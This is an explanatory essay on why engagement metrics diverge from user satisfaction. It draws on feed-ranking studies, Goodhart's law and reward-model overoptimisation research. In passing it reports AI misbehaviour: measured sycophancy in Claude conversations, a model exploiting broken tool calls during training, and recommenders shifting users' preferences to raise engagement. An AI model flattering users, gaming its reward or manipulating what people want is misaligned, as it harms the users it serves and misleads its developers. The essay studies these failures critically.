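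In *Claude's Constitution*, the document that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should not be sycophantic or encourage people to use it or rely on it more than is in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who relies on Claude for emotional support may also need other people. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled.

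This standard is closer to satisfaction than a count of return visits is, but it is much harder to measure. In the constitution, Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude falls short of it. In a May 2026 post quoted by Willison, the company reported that its own measurements found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The constitution's standard applies to how Claude treats people, and a company can train a model on such a standard while still using return visits to decide which version to release.

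## Why engagement and satisfaction come apart

Researchers can ask people what they would choose on reflection, which clicks and return visits do not show. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked Twitter users about the tweets that the site's algorithm had picked for them. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting about ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or staying on a tweet for two minutes.

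### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users from a crowd-working site installed a browser extension. It recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from the accounts each participant followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

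| Outcome | Algorithm compared with chronological order, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or another political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

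If anger followed a bell curve in both timelines, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that a random tweet from the algorithm was angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. Readers felt slightly happier with the algorithm (0.12), but also angrier (0.27). Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms choose algorithms that bring people back.

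Users liked the algorithm's overall selection slightly better than the chronological one. Their engagement differed from what they said they wanted on political tweets, where they preferred the ones the algorithm had not chosen.

The researchers then built a third timeline from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each participant most wanted to see. It was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side and about as much towards the other side as before. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones removed much of the hostile content without this loss of tweets from the other side. Both rankings were exploratory and could only reorder a small pool of tweets, half of which the algorithm had already selected.

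The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a row is unlike scrolling. The algorithm also influenced the chronological timeline, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a related gap after Twitter became X. They asked 715 Americans about their basic values, such as tradition and caring, and used a language model to label the values in posts from their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (average correlation 0.30), but the algorithm tended to promote posts that did not (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

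Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly like and repost what fits their values, but they also reply to argue, and X may give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. They recorded 961 engagements with labelled values, and if the 6.8% share of replies they report applies to these, only about 65 were replies.

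Neither study shows that engagement ranking favours all extreme content. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which Twitter gave about two million users a chronological feed. Compared with that feed, the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources, but there was no evidence that it favoured extreme groups.

### Noise and extreme outputs

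*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link to the goal. The measure may contain noise (regressional), optimisation may reach extreme cases where the old relationship no longer holds (extremal), an intervention may change the causes behind the relationship (causal), or somebody with other goals may exploit the measure (adversarial). Several often happen together.

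Noise is the simplest. Suppose an output's measured score $M$ is its true value $G$ plus an independent error $\varepsilon$, and that both follow bell curves with an average of zero. The expected true value of an output with score $m$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = m\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

If value and noise have equal variance, an output that scores 2 has an expected value of 1, because on average half of its score is noise. An output that scores 4 has an expected value of 2. Choosing the higher-scoring output is still right, but the expected gain is only half the difference in scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that this kind of noise can never make further optimisation harmful.

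A developer who knows how noisy each score is can also correct for the noise. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Reply A scores 2 from a few users, with an error variance of 1, and reply B scores 1.5 from many users, with an error variance of 0.1. The expected true value is then 1 for A and 1.36 for B, so B is the better choice despite its lower score.

The result is different when huge errors are fairly common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if a measure's error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top-scoring items, those with higher scores tend to have lower true value. Watch time may have such errors. Someone who loves a video might watch it twice, but someone who falls asleep might leave it looping for eight hours, so the longest viewings in a log may be the worst evidence of enjoyment.

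A reward model can misjudge extreme outputs even when the measure has no noise. Suppose that satisfaction with an answer of $x$ hundred words is $10x - x^2$, and that every answer in the log has either 100 words, with satisfaction 9, or 200 words, with satisfaction 16. A reward model that fits a straight line through these points predicts 72 for an answer of 1,000 words, when the true value is 0. More logs of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because the line fits them perfectly, so the developer would have to show people longer answers to find it.

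*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the two problems to interpolation and extrapolation. Statistical correction can deal with noise inside the familiar range, but a sudden change outside it is much harder to anticipate.

Facebook's data suggests that what people engage with may differ from what they like or value. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, collected evidence for a workshop of 18 experts from industry and academia. They cite an internal Facebook analysis of posts that surveyed users had rated as good or bad for the world. Among posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, "bad" ratings were more common than average and "good" ones less common. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg's observation that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards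 they don't like the content".

### Producing the sign without its cause

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate causal failure with a teacher who raises a pupil's test score by altering it, without teaching the pupil anything. The score is good evidence of learning only if learning produced it.

The misplaced goodbyes of Meta's assistant are another example, because the logs showed only a correlation between goodbyes and hearts. An experiment that added a goodbye to a random half of replies could show whether goodbyes cause hearts. If they did, the developer would still have to find out whether the goodbyes served users better.

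In adversarial failure, another party responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the story, perhaps a legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them for the reward. Social media has better-documented cases. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that foreign administrators, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular Facebook pages for American identity groups. They mainly reposted content that had already attracted high engagement.

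A model in training can find such openings without intending to deceive, as Composer did with its broken tool calls. The developer assumes some feature of the system will stay constant, but training changes it because the change raises the reward.

### What the reward leaves out

A measure can be accurate about everything it covers and still cause harm because of what it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this in a model where a person cares about several attributes of the world but the optimiser's reward counts only some of them.

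Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. This cap represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. The reward counts only revenue and quality of engagement. The table shows one possible path, with invented starting values and a floor of zero for every attribute.

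| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimiser helps, because it increases attributes that were scarce. After the middle stage, each further gain in the reward reduces diversity and well-being by more than the gain is worth. The reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show when further optimisation becomes harmful.

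Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that more of every attribute is better, that all attributes compete for limited resources, and that the optimiser increases its reward as far as it can. If the process converges, every attribute the reward omits must be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the optimiser could lower one of them further and use the freed resources to raise its reward.

The main theorem adds two conditions: any large enough change to the world must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute omitted from the reward must be able to fall far enough. Optimisation then eventually pushes the total value below any given level, whichever attributes the reward includes.

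Real products only partly meet these conditions. Developers stop training at some point, and omitted attributes do not always compete with the reward. An assistant that gives wrong answers may lose users, so rewarding return visits protects accuracy to some extent. It does less to protect qualities whose absence users don't notice or mind. The theorem describes the direction of a risk without estimating its size.

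The paper also proves that two remedies work within the model. One is to stop the optimiser from changing anything the reward omits, which is difficult when nobody has a complete list of those things. The other is to revise the reward regularly so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. This second remedy guarantees improvement only if the optimiser wastes no resources and the world changes little between revisions. Kuaishou made a revision of this kind when it penalised content farms, but it first had to notice the problem.

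### Impulsive and considered choice

The models so far assume that each user has one set of wishes. Kleinberg and colleagues instead model each user as having an impulsive self and a considered self, and treat the considered self's judgement as what the user really wants.

The user looks at one item after another. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability $q$. While that interest lasts, an item is worth $v$ on average, compared with $W$ for spending the same time elsewhere. With probability $p$, an item also hooks the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If the user visits at all, the expected number of items in a session, $T$, and the expected net benefit, $S$, are

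$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first part of each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the items after the point where the user would rather have stopped. The table uses $v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds considered interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
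| Fairly hard to stop | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very hard to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As hard to stop as the user will accept | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

A session of ten items can therefore bring a net benefit of 10 or 0, and the platform cannot tell which from the session's length. If $p$ rises further, the considered self expects to lose by visiting and stays away, so engagement drops from ten items to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to some of a site's most active users suddenly deleting their accounts. They prove that when only $p$ varies, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

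In this model, engagement is a good guide to benefit when the available changes make content more valuable, but not when they only make it harder to stop. Often a change does both. Content that is slightly harder to put down may also be more enjoyable, in which case engagement and benefit rise together for a while before they stop doing so.

The model assumes that people correctly predict how a visit will turn out on average. Visiting therefore never leaves them worse off on average, because they would stay away if it did. Someone who regularly plans to spend five minutes on an app and stays for an hour does not fit that assumption and can be worse off for visiting.

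### Users whose preferences change

A system can also raise engagement by changing what people want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect the recommender to offer. It compares a recommender trained to please the user immediately with one trained with reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction.

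The researchers scored each recommender's results against users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if a recommender had shown them random items. They used the random recommender to approximate how tastes would change naturally.

| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences after random items |
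|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with all three scores rewarded | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement by moving users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Users' eventual choices had no value by their original standards. The recommender trained for immediate engagement also shifted preferences, but less.

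Rewarding all three scores equally prevented most of this, but engagement fell by 30%, to below the level of the short-term recommender. That is a larger loss than the slight one Carroll and colleagues describe. More encouragingly, the method worked nearly as well when they trained the recommender on a model of users learned from logs, without access to the users' true preferences.

The experiment shows that a system can have an incentive to change people's preferences, but not how often real systems act on it. The researchers set up the simulation so that changing people's preferences would increase the system's reward. They also had to assume a formula for how preferences lead to choices.

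Their measures treat departures from a few trusted baselines as suspect, to avoid having to define which changes are good. They would therefore penalise a recommender for introducing someone to jazz as well as for introducing them to gambling. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalises the problem by giving a person a separate reward function for each state of their preferences, so the same event can receive several scores. It shows that existing alignment techniques can systematically reward questionable influence in this setting.

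### How far optimisation can go

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before the results get worse. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained and tested smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

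They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The large model's score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on such things as the size of the smaller reward model. The second formula is for reinforcement learning. For best-of-N, the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-4 has a true score of 0.64. The score peaks at 1.00 near best-of-150 and falls to 0.66 at best-of-60,000, so nearly all the extra computing power is wasted. The team had chosen the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

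Larger reward models and more data gave better true scores, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true score did not peak any earlier. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the model moved but did not improve the true score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Ordinary noise cannot make the true score fall, so the fall must have had another cause, such as extreme outputs or thick-tailed errors.

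*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. Using GPT-4's preferences as the ground truth, it found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, so removing the reward model does not remove the risk of overoptimisation. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

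Both studies used another model's scores as the ground truth. If Meta repeated the experiment with real hearts as the ground truth, the curve would show when further training stops increasing the number of hearts, but not when hearts stop reflecting satisfaction, which could happen much earlier.

### The case for engagement

The best argument for using engagement as a reward is that people can stop using something they find useless, and they know more about their own lives than a researcher who surveys them. Economists have traditionally given more weight to people's choices than to their stated preferences.

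There is also good evidence that engagement ranking keeps people on a platform. In experiments in 2020 that Cunningham and colleagues cite, largely chronological feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook by an average of 20% over three months, and on Instagram by 10%. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Several platforms reported that retention also fell and did not recover over months or years. The standard feeds in these comparisons used many signals besides engagement, so the differences cannot be attributed to engagement ranking alone. Chronological order is also not neutral, since it raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by 70%.

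Stated preferences have their own faults. People may give the answer they think a researcher wants, or describe the person they would like to be. In the Twitter study, a feed based on what people said they wanted showed them less political content from the other side, which many would consider a loss even if every answer was sincere.

Return visits are more convincing evidence of satisfaction than clicks or minutes. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, impulse can prolong a visit, but people decide deliberately whether to come back. Even in that model, a return visit only shows that the person expects a net benefit above zero. People would return to a product with a net benefit of 0.1 as well as one with a net benefit of 10, so return visits are better for identifying a worthless product than for choosing between two useful ones.

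People may also misjudge how much they benefit from using a platform. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers induced people to give up social media. The participants did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. If continued use were always good evidence of value, most of them should have missed it.

### Surveys, quality scores and longer tests

Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already surveyed users about individual items, such as whether a post was worth their time. They survey a random sample of users, so heavy users do not dominate the answers as they dominate clicks. Since most items never receive an answer, the platforms train a model to predict what people would say.

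Predictions of users' survey answers are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, items with predictions two standard deviations above average will get answers that are, on average, only 0.4 standard deviations above average. The workshop nevertheless concluded that adding survey predictions to engagement can increase retention. This is useful in practice, but much of the evidence comes from results that the companies have not published.

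The evidence for measuring effects over a longer period is more concrete. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that its classifier considered trashy or tabloid-like. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse by removing many quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. Their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

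Companies typically decide whether to launch a change after testing it for only one or two weeks. A test that short would probably have led YouTube to reject its improvement and Facebook to launch its mistake. Longer tests still measured engagement, so they show that people eventually use a trashy feed less, but not how much better off people are with a good one.

Platforms can also drop a signal where they know it misleads. In 2021 Facebook stopped promoting political posts on the basis of predicted comments and shares. This fits Epstein and colleagues' suspicion about replies and the Twitter results, in which the conflict with users' wishes was confined to politics. It fits less well with another view from the workshop, that effortful engagement such as a long comment is more valuable for retention than quick engagement, because an angry reply also takes effort. Such changes may reduce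 engagement only slightly, since Milli and colleagues cite a study in which showing hostile posts lower on Twitter did not reduce liking or sharing.

Asking users about their lives as a whole would come closest to measuring satisfaction, but Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom alter well-being or overall satisfaction enough for a typical experiment to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need about 157,000 answers in each group. If one person in fifty answered, it would have to invite nearly eight million people per group.

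Survey questions about specific experiences are more sensitive measures. For example, ranking changes can measurably alter how many people report harassment. A chatbot company could ask a random sample of users, a few weeks after a conversation, whether they followed the advice and whether it was good. It could report vulnerable users' answers separately.
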